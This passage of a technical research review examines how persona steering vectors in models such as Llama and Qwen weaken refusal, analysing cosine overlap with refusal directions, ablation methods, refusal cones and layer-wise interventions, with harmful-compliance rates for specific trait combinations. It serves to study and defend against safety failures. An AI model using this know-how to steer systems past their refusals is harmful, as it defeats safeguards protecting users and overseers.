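and it accounts for about two thirds of the variation. The ten points come from only five directions, though, since each low end is a high end reversed. Even the five are not fully independent, because the directions for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness have cosines of 0.41 to 0.44 with one another.

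The cosine predicts the directional part, $O$, even better. Its correlation with $O$ over the five traits is −0.97, and it predicts the wrong sign only for extraversion, where the overlap is too small to predict much. With five points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.60 to nearly −1, so the relationship is probably real but its strength is very uncertain. In this model at least, overlap predicts well which end of a trait does more damage.

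Cosine similarity is a poor explanation for why steering toward either end of a trait raises harmful compliance so much. At a cosine of zero, the fitted line predicts a harmful-compliance rate of 53%, compared with 3.8% without steering. For high conscientiousness, the trait most opposed to refusal, it predicts 81%, a rise of about 77 points. Of those points, 49 would remain if the trait had no overlap with refusal, so on this fit, overlap accounts for little more than a third of the rise even for this trait.

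The rate rose above its unsteered level of about 4% at all five trait ends that lean towards refusal. It reached only 8.7% for high neuroticism, but between 29.5% and 62.5% for the others. A purely directional effect should have left these rates at about 4%, although it could also have made $E$ positive because the unsteered rate is close to zero.

Low conscientiousness is the hardest case for the overlap account to explain. Its vector aligns with the refusal direction about twice as strongly as the high-neuroticism vector does, yet steering with it produced more than three times as many unsafe answers. In one published example, the model steered this way refuses curtly, which the researchers attribute to this alignment. On average, though, this steering produced nearly eight times as many unsafe answers as no steering.

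### How small cosines add up

Small cosines can still matter here because the steering acts at eight layers. If later layers passed every push along unchanged, the total shift along the refusal direction would be the sum of the cosines at the steered layers, multiplied by the steering strength:

$$\Delta = \alpha \sum_{\ell} \cos(v_\ell, \hat{r}_\ell)$$

At a strength of 1, high conscientiousness shifts the activations by −1.36 along the refusal direction, and high agreeableness shifts them by −1.29. The persona that combines the two traits therefore shifts the activations by about 2.6 units against refusal, although neither trait's cosine similarity with the refusal direction falls below −0.23 at any layer.

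For comparison, the distance between the averages for harmful and harmless requests grows from 2.5 units at layer 8, the first steered layer, to 7.7 at layer 24. If the distance grew steadily, it would be about 4.8 at the last steered layer, and the push would cover more than half of it. At layer 24, the push would cover about a third. A push of this size could plausibly change many responses from refusal to compliance, and this combined persona had the highest rate of all 24 personas, at 81.8%.

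The sum is only a rough estimate, since it treats the refusal direction as the same at every layer and ignores how later layers change the added vectors. The paper also reports that steering towards a single trait moved the activations at layer 24 more than 40 units from their unsteered values. The strongest steering in the main experiments used vectors of length 4, and eight of these can't add up to more than 32 units. The later layers must therefore have enlarged the displacement, and they may also have turned it towards or away from refusal.

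### Opposite vectors with nearly the same effect

The combined personas provide a harder test, because some of them are exact opposites. The vector for high conscientiousness and high agreeableness pushes 2.6 units against refusal and led to 81.8% unsafe answers. Reversing its sign gives low conscientiousness and low agreeableness, which pushes 2.6 units towards refusal and led to 73.0%. When low neuroticism is added to the first vector, it pushes 3.2 units against refusal and led to 69.3% unsafe answers, while the exact opposite of this new vector led to 70.8%.

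Across all fourteen combined personas, the estimated shift correlates with harmful compliance at only about −0.1. The researchers acknowledge that their linear account works for single traits in this model but misses some of how combinations behave.

To see how serious this is, let $R$ be the refusal signal at some later layer and expand it in the size of the push:

$$R(h + \alpha v) \approx R(h) + \alpha\, v \cdot \nabla R + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, v^\top H v$$

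The gradient $\nabla R$ describes how the later signal responds to a small change at the steered layer, and $H$ describes how that response changes. The cosine similarity between $v$ and the refusal direction is a good proxy for the middle term only if the gradient points roughly along the refusal direction. Whatever the gradient is, the middle term changes sign when $v$ does, so a vector that weakens refusal of a given request through this term must strengthen it when reversed.

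A linear effect can raise both rates only if the two vectors break refusal on different requests. For example, if $v$ broke refusal on half of the requests and $-v$ broke it on the other half, compliance would rise from 0% to 50% under each vector. But the observed rates, 81.8% and 73.0%, add up to 154.8%, so at least 54.8% of the requests got an unsafe answer under both vectors. Even if these include every request that got an unsafe answer without steering, about half of all requests were answered safely without steering but unsafely under both vectors. No linear effect, whether from overlap or anything else, can produce that. The last term in the expansion can, because it has the same sign for $v$ and $-v$. We would also expect such a term from general disruption.

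Some of these answers may not be real compliance. The researchers inspected the answers from the conscientious and agreeable persona and found them coherent and on topic. But some answers from a persona whose traits included low conscientiousness and low agreeableness were incoherent, and the classifier often labelled them unsafe because they contained fragments of harmful text. When the researchers sorted the failures, they found that 38% of the answers to violent requests that had been labelled unsafe were refusals. The true overlap between the two sets of requests may therefore be smaller than 54.8%. The researchers also didn't test random vectors of the same length, which would show how much of $E$ comes from adding any vector of that size.

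### Overlap predicts best under weak steering

The expansion also implies that overlap should matter more under weak steering, because halving the strength halves the middle term but divides the last one by four. *Persona Non Grata* includes a relevant test, although it was designed for another purpose. The researchers steered towards five of the personas at five strengths, and average harmful compliance rose from 11.3% at a quarter of the normal strength to 70.2% at double the normal strength.

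By estimated shift, the conscientious and agreeable persona is the most opposed to refusal, followed by high openness, a mixed persona, high neuroticism and low conscientiousness. Setting the same personas with a prompt gives exactly the reverse order. The researchers report the rank correlation between the prompted and steered rates at each strength, so reversing its sign gives the correlation between the steered rates and the overlap with refusal. The resulting correlation is 0.9 at a quarter and a half of the normal strength, 0.8 at normal strength, 0.6 at one and a half times and 0.5 at double.

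The decline is consistent with a directional effect that dominates under weak steering and a less selective effect that dominates as steering gets stronger. This is weak evidence, because there are only five personas and swapping two adjacent personas in the ranking changes the correlation by 0.1. Strong steering also brings many of the rates closer to their ceiling, which makes their order less meaningful. Still, the decline suggests that studies using strong steering will tend to underestimate how much cosine similarity matters.

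### Other models

In Qwen3.5-9B, all five traits' cosines with the refusal direction have the same sign as in Llama, so the overlap account predicts the same pattern, but that pattern didn't appear. The ten single-trait personas led to between 2.5% and 8.0% unsafe answers, compared with 2.8% for a neutral prompt. The end that opposes refusal led to more unsafe answers for openness and agreeableness but not for the other three traits. Low conscientiousness led to more unsafe answers than high conscientiousness (7.5% and 3.5%). These differences are small enough that chance could account for most of them.

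The steering was strong enough to affect Qwen3.5-9B with some trait combinations. High conscientiousness with high extraversion and low agreeableness led to 44.5% unsafe answers. High conscientiousness with high agreeableness led to 23.5%, and its exact opposite to 25.0%, which repeats the result in Llama. In the pair that includes neuroticism, the vector that leans towards refusal led to 13.8% unsafe answers, compared with 1.3% for the other vector.

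Steering hardly changed how often Gemma-3-27B gave unsafe answers. The rate was between 9.5% and 11.7% for every steered persona, compared with 10.7% for a neutral prompt. The researchers take this as a sign that Gemma's safety training withstands this kind of steering, but the steering may have been too weak. They used vectors of length 1 in every model, and they checked only in Llama that this produced about as much of the intended personality in everyday conversation as a prompt does. If the vectors didn't change Gemma's personality either, we can't use its unchanged safety to judge how much the persona and refusal directions overlap.

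Vectors of equal length are unlikely to have equally strong effects in different models, because the models' activations differ in length. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the average length of activations at a late layer in three models of similar size, and found 39.6 in Llama-3.1-8B, 22.7 in Mistral-7B and 783.2 in Qwen-3-8B. A vector of length 1 is therefore about 2.5% of the typical activation length in that layer of Llama and 0.13% in that layer of Qwen. The paper didn't measure Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3.5-9B, so this doesn't prove that the vectors were too small for either model. Still, the results can't show that one model is more robust than another until someone scales the vectors to each model's activations.

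The clearest case of opposite traits moving compliance in opposite directions comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. With steering four times as strong as in the Llama experiment, 60.0% of answers were unsafe under high conscientiousness and agreeableness, 28.8% in the neutral condition, and 9.4% under low conscientiousness. Overlap predicts this pattern if the cosines have the same signs as in Llama, but the paper doesn't report them for this model. The researchers suspect that such strong steering may have garbled some of the low-conscientiousness answers. In a smaller test at normal strength, low conscientiousness led to 33.8% unsafe answers.

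### Large cosines that come from the wording

All the cosines so far have been small, but Ghandeharioun and colleagues found much larger ones between their user personas and refusal in Llama 2 13B: 0.88 for a selfish user, 0.76 for a power-seeking user and 0.74 for an unlawful one. Subtracting the vectors with high cosines generally made the model answer harmful requests more often, so they conclude that a persona vector's geometry can be used to predict its effect on refusal.

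However, cosine similarity only loosely predicts a vector's effect. Subtracting the power-seeking vector raised the share of requests answered from 39% to only 42%, while subtracting the unlawful vector, which has a slightly lower cosine with the refusal vector, raised it to 48%. If cosine similarity determined the effect, subtracting the refusal vector itself, with a cosine of 1, should have raised the share most, but it also reached only 42%. Adding a control vector for users who prefer coffee to tea raised it to 45%. Differences in vector length could explain some of these results, but the control shows that a change of a few points need not have anything to do with refusal.

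The size of the cosines is also suspect because of how the researchers built the vectors. They turned each statement about a persona into a question with the answers "Yes" and "No" and took the difference between the activations at the two answers. They randomised which answer was A and which was B, so the letters shouldn't matter. But "Yes" always indicated the persona, and the refusal vector came from questions of the same kind, in which "Yes" meant refusing. Every vector could therefore contain a component that separates "Yes" from "No".

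Suppose the selfish vector is $s + y$ and the refusal vector is $t + y$, where $y$ is the shared yes-or-no component. If $s$, $t$ and $y$ are perpendicular and equally long, then

$$\cos(s + y,\; t + y) = \frac{\lVert y \rVert^2}{\sqrt{2}\,\lVert y \rVert \cdot \sqrt{2}\,\lVert y \rVert} = \frac{1}{2}$$

so the cosine is 0.5 although selfishness and refusal have nothing in common. Two unrelated personas would look closely related for the same reason.

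Ghandeharioun and colleagues' comparisons show that cosine similarity can reflect something other than meaning. They reversed the antisocial vectors so that, for instance, the reversed selfish vector should mean roughly the same as the altruistic one. But the vectors that predicted "Yes" resembled one another more than they resembled those that predicted "No", regardless of meaning. The pattern appeared in early layers, was strongest around the middle layer where the researchers steered, and never quite disappeared. Their vectors for refusing and for fulfilling requests, which should be opposites, also had a very high cosine in the early layers.

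The cosines are still informative. When the researchers compared only vectors that predict "Yes", the prosocial and antisocial personas separated into two groups from the middle layers onwards, and those groups matched the effects on refusal. A shared component inflates all the cosines but can leave their order roughly intact, so the ranking of personas is more trustworthy than the figure of 0.88. That figure can't be compared with the −0.16 for conscientiousness in *Persona Non Grata*, which built its trait directions from matched sentences and had no answer words to confuse with the trait.

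*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports another way a method can create overlap. The researchers used a linear map to carry directions from one model into another. Even random directions had cosines of up to 0.515 with the second model's refusal direction after mapping, because the map pushed its outputs toward that direction. Persona studies within one model use no such map, but the result shows why 0.045, the limit for directions drawn at random, may be too low a threshold for directions that have been through some procedure. A fairer threshold would come from putting unrelated material, such as a preference for coffee, through the same procedure as the traits and measuring its cosines with refusal.

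### What the cosine can miss

A low cosine can also be misleading. Sun and colleagues had three chat models play 30 characters in long conversations and recorded the activations just before each answer. They then tried to identify the character from an activation, using either its cosine similarity to other activations or a linear probe, which learns a weight for each entry of the vector. They scored both methods by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen example of a character scores higher for that character than a randomly chosen example of another one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

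| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, all dimensions | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Cosine similarity, ten dimensions chosen by the probe | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Cosine similarity, ten dimensions with the most variation | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |

In Qwen and Mistral, cosine similarity did little better than guessing, even though the probe found the information in the activations. Keeping only ten well-chosen dimensions recovered much of the lost performance, but keeping the ten with the most variation made performance slightly worse. The characters apparently differ in dimensions that contribute little to the length of the activations, while cosine similarity over all dimensions mostly reflects the other dimensions.

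The result applies only partly to trait and refusal directions. Sun and colleagues compared whole activations, whereas these directions are differences of means, which remove whatever the two sets of texts share. They also didn't steer the models or measure refusal, and the gap largely vanished when they classified the sentiment of single sentences. But the underlying problem remains when we compare two directions, because cosine similarity gives every dimension the same weight per unit of length, whether later layers use it heavily or not at all. Ghandeharioun and colleagues defend the measure on the grounds that models seem to represent many concepts as directions. That is a good reason to think the directions mean something, but it doesn't show that the angle between two of them predicts how changing one will affect the other.

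The gradient from the expansion above gives a better predictor. Lee, Breck and Arditi used it to find features that strengthen the refusal signal at a later layer, and $v \cdot \nabla R$ would estimate how a trait direction affects that signal. Unlike cosine similarity, it would include the effect of components of $v$ that are perpendicular to the refusal direction at the steered layer but reduce refusal at later layers. It would still miss the damage that $v$ and $-v$ cause equally.

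A trait's direction may also change with the persona the model adopts. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted vectors for the same traits while the model played different prompted characters, and found that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness differed materially between characters. Steering effects and probe performance differed along with the directions. Researchers normally measure the cosine between the trait and refusal directions in the default assistant. If steering changes these representations in similar ways to prompting, that cosine describes the model less well once steering has changed its persona.

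## Does removing the refusal component restore refusal?

If a steering vector weakens refusal because it overlaps with the refusal direction, removing its refusal component should restore refusal. Li and colleagues were the first to test this, and they found that about four fifths of the effect on harmful compliance remained. Li and Kasneci, in the paper subtitled *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, repeated the test with more jailbreaks and then searched for a better direction to remove.

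### How much safety the ablation recovered

They built multiple-choice vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, three behaviours that steering changes reliably, and added them to two Qwen models and a Llama model. They gave the models harmful requests from JailbreakBench in seven forms, as written and with each of six jailbreaks. The table gives harmful-compliance rates averaged over the vectors and forms. The share undone is the drop in compliance after ablation divided by the rise from steering. It is not in the paper.

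| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal component removed | Share of the rise undone | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 13% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 45% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 15% | 2.3% |

Removing the refusal component restored a good deal of refusal in Qwen 14B and very little in the other two models. In Llama's worst condition, harmful compliance was 51.2% before the ablation and 51.4% after.

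Removing the refusal component can work when the overlap is large. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) reports that this ablation undid an average of 82% of the damage for vectors whose mean cosines with the refusal direction had absolute values between 0.22 and 0.59. The small recoveries in Qwen 7B and Llama therefore suggest that most of the damage in those models comes from the rest of the vector.

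In Qwen 7B, adding the vectors raised harmful compliance by 10.5 points and subtracting them lowered it by 7.6, averaged over the results that Li and Kasneci list for each vector and jailbreak. $O$ is therefore about 9 points and $E$ only about 1.4, so nearly all of the effect reverses with the direction of steering. General disruption would not reverse this way. This suggests that the vectors push Qwen 7B in some direction that weakens refusal, though the standard refusal direction accounts for little of the push.

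The results for Llama are less clear, because subtracting the vectors also raised harmful compliance, by 3.4 points on average. Part of this comes from averaging over different behaviours. The power-seeking vector raised compliance more when subtracted (6.6 points) than when added (1.7), while the corrigibility vector had nearly all its effect when added. But the self-awareness vector raised compliance whether it was added or subtracted, which is hard to explain as movement along a single direction. Llama's unsteered rate was also only 1.5%, so subtraction could have lowered it by at most 1.5 points.

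### Searching for a better direction to remove

Li and Kasneci replaced the refusal direction with a direction $b$ of length 1, which they found by optimisation for each steering vector. They remove $b$ from the vector and stretch the result back to its original length:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot b)\,b, \qquad v^* = \frac{\lVert v \rVert}{\lVert v' \rVert}\, v'$$

The search has three goals:

- On harmful requests, the model steered with $v^*$ should be at least as likely to use refusal words as the unsteered model.
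- On prompts about the trait, its answers should stay close to those that the original vector produced.
- On harmless requests that sound harmful, refusal words should not become more likely than they were without steering.

The search minimises a measure of lost refusal for the first goal and treats the other two as limits. The measure compares the two models over a set $W$ of words that often appear in refusals:

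$$D = \sum_{w \in W} p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a word in the unsteered model and $q$ is its probability in the steered one. Suppose the unsteered model gives a refusal word a probability of 0.8. If steering lowers this to 0.4, the word adds 0.55 to $D$. If steering raises it to 0.9, the word adds −0.09. Steering therefore scores better in the search if it makes the model refuse more than it did without steering.

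After the correction, harmful compliance fell below the unsteered rate in both Qwen models and came within a percentage point of it in Llama. The search used only plain requests and three fixed jailbreak templates, but the improvement carried over to three automated jailbreaks. It did not always hold at the strongest steering. For example, the corrected corrigibility vector still raised harmful compliance in Llama by 12.5 points under one jailbreak.

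The corrected vectors also kept most of their intended effect. In GPT-4o's ratings, they shifted behaviour by an average of 105% of the original vectors' shift in Qwen 7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen 14B. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming wording, the false refusal rate never rose more than 3.2 percentage points above the unsteered rate. For steering a model safely, this is a large improvement on removing the refusal direction.

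### What the learned direction can and can't reveal

Li and Kasneci suggest that the improvement occurs because refusal has several directions and the standard one misses the part that these vectors oppose. Alternatively, the vectors may first change how the model represents harm or itself, and that change may then weaken refusal.

The paper doesn't report the cosine between the learned direction and the refusal direction, though this would be an obvious check. It reports only the cosines between the directions learned for different behaviours, which range from 0.24 to 0.84. These directions are clearly related, though the power-seeking direction tends to be the least similar to the others.

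Even the missing cosine would settle less than it seems to, because the search has more freedom than the phrase "removing a component" suggests. Take any direction $w$ of length 1 that lies less than 90 degrees from $v$, and choose $b$ along

$$v - (v \cdot w)\,w$$

Removing this $b$ from $v$ leaves $(v \cdot w)\,w$, which still points along $w$ after stretching. The search can therefore replace the steering vector with any vector of the same length within 90 degrees of it, including one that pushes towards refusal.

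Suppose that $v$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to the refusal direction $\hat{r}$. The search could still turn it into $v^* = 0.95\,v + 0.31\,\hat{r}$, which is nearly the same vector and would probably produce nearly the same trait, but now pushes towards refusal. The direction removed to get there is $0.31\,v - 0.95\,\hat{r}$, which has a cosine of −0.95 with the refusal direction. A reader who saw only that cosine might wrongly conclude that $v$ had damaged refusal by directly overlapping with the refusal direction. Comparing the cosines of $v$ and $v^*$ with the refusal direction would be more informative.

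For the same geometric reason, another experiment in the paper can't show how many directions refusal has. Li and Kasneci removed two, four and eight learned directions from the power-seeking vector in Qwen 7B. Harmful compliance was between 6.0 and 8.7 points below the unsteered rate, compared with 6.8 points below for a single direction. They interpret this as a sign that one direction captures the harmful component well enough. But removing one direction can already produce any vector within 90 degrees of the original, and removing more can't extend that range, so one would be enough here however many directions refusal has.

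Results from Qwen 7B are direct evidence that the correction does more than repair damage. If it only removed a harmful push, steering with the corrected vectors should leave harmful compliance at its unsteered level. Instead, adding them lowered it by 8.8 points on average, and subtracting them lowered it by 15.3. An added push towards refusal doesn't explain both drops, because subtracting the vector would reverse that push. The search tried both signs of steering and apparently found vectors that strengthen refusal whether added or subtracted, through some effect in later layers.

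The two limits keep the search from adding refusal indiscriminately. When Li and Kasneci dropped the limit on false refusals for the corrigibility vector in Llama, false refusals rose by 13 points. Dropping both limits raised them by 50 points.

We can't use the learned direction to determine which of the two explanations is right, because the search rewards any direction that makes refusal words more likely. Such a direction could protect a second refusal direction, restore the model's recognition of harm, keep the model in its assistant character, or add refusal the model never had. A successful search shows that the vector can be made safe while keeping its effect, but not why it was unsafe.

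A smaller experiment in the paper gives better evidence about the cause because it fixes the direction in advance. The researchers averaged the directions they had learned for the three behaviours and removed the average from a sycophancy vector they had not used in the search. In Qwen 7B, this reduced the rise in harmful compliance from 10.6 points to 4.7, a 56% reduction. Removing the refusal direction from the other three vectors had reduced the rise by 13%. The vectors probably share a harmful component that the standard refusal direction mostly doesn't capture. The sycophancy vector had raised rated sycophancy by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, so this component can increase harmful compliance with hardly any of the named trait. But the experiment tested one vector in one model, and the result doesn't identify what the component represents.

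### One refusal direction or several?

The first explanation holds only if refusal has more than one direction, and the evidence on this looks contradictory. Wang and colleagues found that one direction was enough for harmful requests. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found regions of refusal directions with up to five dimensions.

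These findings are compatible, because a direction can be enough to control refusal without being the only one that does. Wang and colleagues extracted directions in three ways and found that distinct ones worked about equally well. Removing one direction from a model's activations may therefore disable refusal, while removing it from a steering vector only stops the vector from affecting refusal along that direction. The vector can still weaken refusal along others. Arditi and colleagues' result therefore did not imply that removing the refusal direction from a steering vector would restore safety.

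Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions by their effects on the model's answers, where the standard method compares average activations. Their requirements were much like the three that Arditi and colleagues used to pick a candidate, except that refusal also had to become steadily more likely as they added more of the direction. They then looked for sets of perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ in which every mixture with non-negative weights also meets these requirements:

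$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

Such a set is a cone. Its weights can't be negative because a negative weight would reduce refusal. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, although the weakest directions in a cone got worse as they added dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones.

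If a steering vector pushed equally against five such directions, and each mattered equally, removing one would undo a fifth of the damage. That is not far from the 13% and 15% in the table, but this may be a coincidence, because nobody has reported how strongly these steering vectors overlap with the cones. The standard direction may also be an imprecise estimate. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed their optimised directions from the activations, scores on a test of truthful answering fell about 40% less than when they removed the standard one, which suggests that the standard direction has components unrelated to refusal.

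Refusal directions that are not perpendicular cause a similar problem. The 11 directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, some of which come from refusals of questions that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities, typically have cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. Suppose that a steering vector points exactly against one of these directions and a researcher removes another that has cosine $c$ with it. The share of the push that remains is

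$$1 - c^2$$

or between 64% and 84% for those cosines. Using the wrong refusal direction would leave most of the damage in place, even though the two directions are closely related.

Adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal, such as a moral objection or a statement of confusion. Their effects may be similar partly because the steering was strong. In 31 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, the models refused at least 88% of the harmful requests and 85% of the harmless ones, which left little room for differences. However, features from a sparse autoencoder support a common mechanism. A small core of these features recurs across the kinds of refusal, alongside others that are specific to one style or subject.

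Removing the directions from the activations showed the differences again. Most directions built from a single kind of refusal eliminated only a small share of refusals on a mixed test, while a direction built from all 11 kinds eliminated 70% to 87%, depending on the model. Removing this mixed direction from steering vectors would be worth trying, because it may capture more of what the kinds of refusal have in common. Li and Kasneci compared their method only with the standard direction.

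The one-direction result does not hold for every kind of refusal. When Wang and colleagues instructed two models to refuse everything, even five directions did not reliably control the refusals, and the directions for harmful requests had little effect on them. If a persona declines requests because of its character, its refusals could resemble these more than ordinary safety refusals.

### How perpendicular directions interact

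Even if refusal had a single direction, a steering vector without its refusal component could still weaken refusal through later layers. Let $f$ be what the next layer computes and adds to the residual stream $h$. With the ablated vector $v'$, the projection on the refusal direction after that layer is

$$\hat{r} \cdot (h + \alpha v') + \hat{r} \cdot f(h + \alpha v') = \hat{r} \cdot h + \hat{r} \cdot f(h + \alpha v')$$

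Only the last term still depends on the steering. For example, a layer might subtract half a unit along the refusal direction for each unit of agreement with the user in its input. A steering vector that adds four units of agreement, and nothing along the refusal direction, would then lower the refusal signal by two units one layer later.

Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the standard one. They removed each direction in turn from the activations and tracked the other at the last token of harmful requests. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

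They therefore proposed a stricter condition than being perpendicular, which they call representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if removing one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer considered:

$$\cos(h_\ell, \lambda) = \cos(h_\ell^{-\mu}, \lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(h_\ell, \mu) = \cos(h_\ell^{-\lambda}, \mu)$$

Here $h_\ell^{-\mu}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ with $\mu$ removed throughout the model. By adding this condition to their search, the researchers found several directions that barely affected one another and still controlled refusal better than random vectors, though the ones they found later were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of these directions together had a larger effect than removing one, as we would expect if they act at least partly separately.

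This is the best evidence that a steering vector could weaken refusal along directions that the standard ablation does not remove. It is weaker evidence that the directions represent different things. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised them all towards the same target answers, which they had generated using the standard direction. They acknowledge that this may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

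The two explanations may also overlap, because a direction that represents harm could pass the tests for a refusal direction. Adding Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction, for example, can cause refusal. If one of the several refusal directions actually represents harm, then "the vector pushes against another refusal direction" and "the vector makes the request look less harmful" describe the same event.

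To separate them, researchers would need directions whose roles they had established before looking at the steering vector. They could remove the harmfulness direction, a set of independent refusal directions and the Assistant Axis from the same vector, one at a time, and compare how much refusal each removal restores. Removing random directions would serve as a control. They should keep the steering strength fixed and avoid tuning any direction on the vector being tested. Later layers can turn one kind of signal into another, so researchers would also have to measure the harm and refusal signals at each layer after the one where they steer.

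## At which layer is refusal lost?

Removing parts of a steering vector can show which parts weaken refusal, but not how later layers respond to the parts that remain. Those layers may stop the refusal signal from forming, or the signal may form but not be expressed as a refusal. Intervening at different layers should distinguish these possibilities. Zhong and Li ran the main experiment of this kind, and they place the persona's effect at the expression stage.

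### Steering and removing the compliant persona

They added their compliant direction at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) and Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers). The compliant direction's cosine similarity with the refusal direction at that layer was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Both models then answered the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a public benchmark.

In some conditions, the researchers also ablated the compliant direction from the activations at a single layer. In others, they added the refusal direction, either before the steering (at layer 14) or after it. The table gives refusal rates and the share of the lost refusals that each intervention restored. The shares are calculated from figures in the paper, which does not report them.

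| Condition | Llama refusals | Loss restored | Qwen refusals | Loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4% | – | 69.0% | – |
| Compliant steering only | 1.6% | – | 31.9% | – |
| Compliant direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 0% | 28.1% | −10% |
| Removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 99% | 67.1% | 95% |
| Removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 88% | 75.7% | 118% |
| Removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 50% | 38.3% | 17% |
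| Random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 0% | 32.3% | 1% |
| Refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 1% | 23.0% | −24% |
| Added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 43% | 69.6% | 102% |
| Added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 67% | 70.0% | 103% |

Adding the refusal direction helped only in late layers, and removing the compliant direction worked only in a narrow band of late layers. Zhong and Li argue that early additions should also have helped if steering had stopped the model from computing refusal. They conclude that the persona gates refusal, meaning that it controls whether the refusal signal affects the answer. In the abstract for the conference listing, they claim only that personas "can condition refusal", which is easier to defend.

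### Why removal works best at layer 20

The objections in this and the next three subsections follow from the published methods and figures in Zhong and Li's paper, but are not in the paper itself. The first objection is that the experimental design partly guarantees the layer pattern.

Removal at layer 18 comes too early to do anything about a vector that enters at layer 20. At layer 20, the researchers removed the compliant direction immediately after adding it. If $v$ is the compliant direction and $\hat{v}$ is the same direction scaled to length 1, the result is

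$$(h + \alpha v) - \big((h + \alpha v)\cdot \hat{v}\big)\,\hat{v} \;=\; h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

The steering strength $\alpha$ cancels, leaving the unsteered activation without its component along the compliant direction. The 96.8% is therefore Llama's refusal rate without steering and without that component, so we should expect it to be close to 97.4%. Any vector that weakened refusal from layer 20 would probably give a similar result, whatever it represented.

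The results at layers 22 and 24 are more informative, because removing the added vector can't undo what layers that read it have already written in other directions. By layer 22, two more layers have read the vector, but removing it there still restored 88% of the lost refusals in Llama, so those two layers seem to have had little lasting effect on refusal. Removing it at layer 24 failed to restore half of the lost refusals in Llama and more than four fifths in Qwen. This is decent evidence that the vector weakens refusal mainly through the layers after 22.

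But this doesn't rule out direct overlap. Removing the compliant direction also removes its component that points against refusal. If that component had been reducing the refusal signal, removing the direction at layer 20 or 22 would have stopped the reduction too.

The experiment is also limited in a more basic way as evidence about personas, because a vector added at layer 20 can't affect earlier layers except through the words the model goes on to write. Models normally detect harm and form the refusal signal in those earlier layers, so the compliant vector had to act late if it acted at all. A persona set by a prompt can affect the earlier layers directly.

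The random direction is a weak control. Its cosine with the compliant direction was below 0.03, so removing it took away less than 0.1% of the added vector's squared length and left the steering in place. The researchers also ran this control only at layer 22, although in the introduction they present it as a comparison for layer 20. A better control would be a vector that weakens refusal but is unrelated to personality, such as Xiong and colleagues' JSON vector. Researchers could add it at layer 20 and remove it at the same four layers. If recovery again peaked at layer 20 and then faded, the pattern would be weak evidence about personas in particular.

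In Qwen, removing the compliant direction at layer 22 produced about 21 more refusals than the unsteered model gave. Undoing the steering can't explain these extra refusals, so the compliant direction may partly determine which requests Qwen refuses without steering.

### Adding the refusal direction early and late

The main evidence for a late gate over direct overlap is that pushing the model towards refusal early, at layer 14, did not restore refusal. If the compliant vector simply subtracted from the refusal signal, this push should carry forward to layer 20 and offset the subtraction. Instead, refusal stayed at 2.6% in Llama and fell to 23.0% in Qwen.

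However, the answers in this condition gave away almost no harmful information. The safety classifier Llama Guard labelled 98.1% of Llama's answers unsafe, but a GPT-4o judge that scored leaked harmful information from 0 to 3 gave them an average of 0.01. That is lower than the 0.05 for the unsteered model, which refused almost everything. In Qwen, Llama Guard flagged 78.3% of answers, and the average leakage was again 0.01. Zhong and Li counted an answer as getting past refusal if it contained no refusal phrase and either of two classifiers judged it harmful, so most of these answers count as harmful compliance.

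Llama Guard labeled even some refusals unsafe. When the researchers combined early addition with removal of the compliant direction at layer 22, it flagged 85.9% of Llama's answers, but only 61.3% counted as getting past refusal, so at least 24.6% must have contained a refusal phrase and still been labeled unsafe. The average leakage score was 0.00. Without examples, it is hard to know whether these answers were garbled or the classifier just mislabeled them.

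The same combination suggests that adding the refusal direction early does damage of its own. In Llama, removing the compliant direction at layer 22 restored refusal to 85.9%, but also adding the refusal direction at layer 14 reduced it to 31.9%. Zhong and Li acknowledge that early addition may introduce "a separate failure mode" and base their claim on the removal experiments instead, although the design of those experiments partly guarantees the pattern they found.

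They checked that adding the refusal direction early could make the models refuse harmless requests. But they didn't report adding it on the harmful requests without the compliant vector, which would show whether the strange answers depend on the persona.

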